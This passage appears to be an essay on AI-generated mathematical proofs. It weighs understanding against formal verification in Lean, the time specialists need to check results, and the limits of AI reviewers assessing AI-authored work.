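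Other mathematicians regard correctness as only part of the aim. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London argues that mathematicians have always built structures to understand them, and that knowing why a result holds is as important as knowing that it does (quoted from the Financial Times in 72news.ru's *FT*, 2026). According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, the open letter from Fields medallists warned that the rush to solve problems could undermine the purpose of mathematics. Better verification would not answer either objection, because both apply even when the proofs are correct.

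OpenAI's October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a major problem in geometry, removed several technical difficulties from the work of the number theorist Dongryul Kim. He thinks it is good that the problem has been solved, but does not know whether anyone understands the proof. A result can evidently be useful before people understand it. But this proof had not yet passed verification, so anyone who relies on it takes a risk that a Lean proof would greatly reduce.

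Another view is that people must make certain decisions, however good the software becomes. The fidelity audit by Eigner and colleagues leaves four such decisions to the researcher. The norm that AGMAI defends goes further and requires authors to understand the whole argument. These demands take very different amounts of time. Five minutes was enough for Buzzard with the group-scheme counterexample, and at that rate specialists could check 372 main statements in 31 hours. Unfamiliar definitions would add time, and the method works only for results with a Lean proof, but it is far more practical than reading every manuscript in full. It would give mathematicians reliable theorems, but not the understanding that Caraiani wants.

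For work without a formal proof, some argue that only AI reviewers can keep pace with AI authors, which resembles the cost argument for blueprints. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers anticipated many of the objections that humans raised. But OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that the correctness of research-level proofs is hard to establish without expert review. Models also tend to share one another's mistakes.

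An AI reviewer's performance depends heavily on what it is given. The one that Luo and colleagues tested needed the logs and code to do better than chance. An editor could use such a reviewer to decide which papers experts should review first, provided that people also check a sample of the papers it passes. But only nine of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues surveyed came with the seeds or traces that this kind of review needs.
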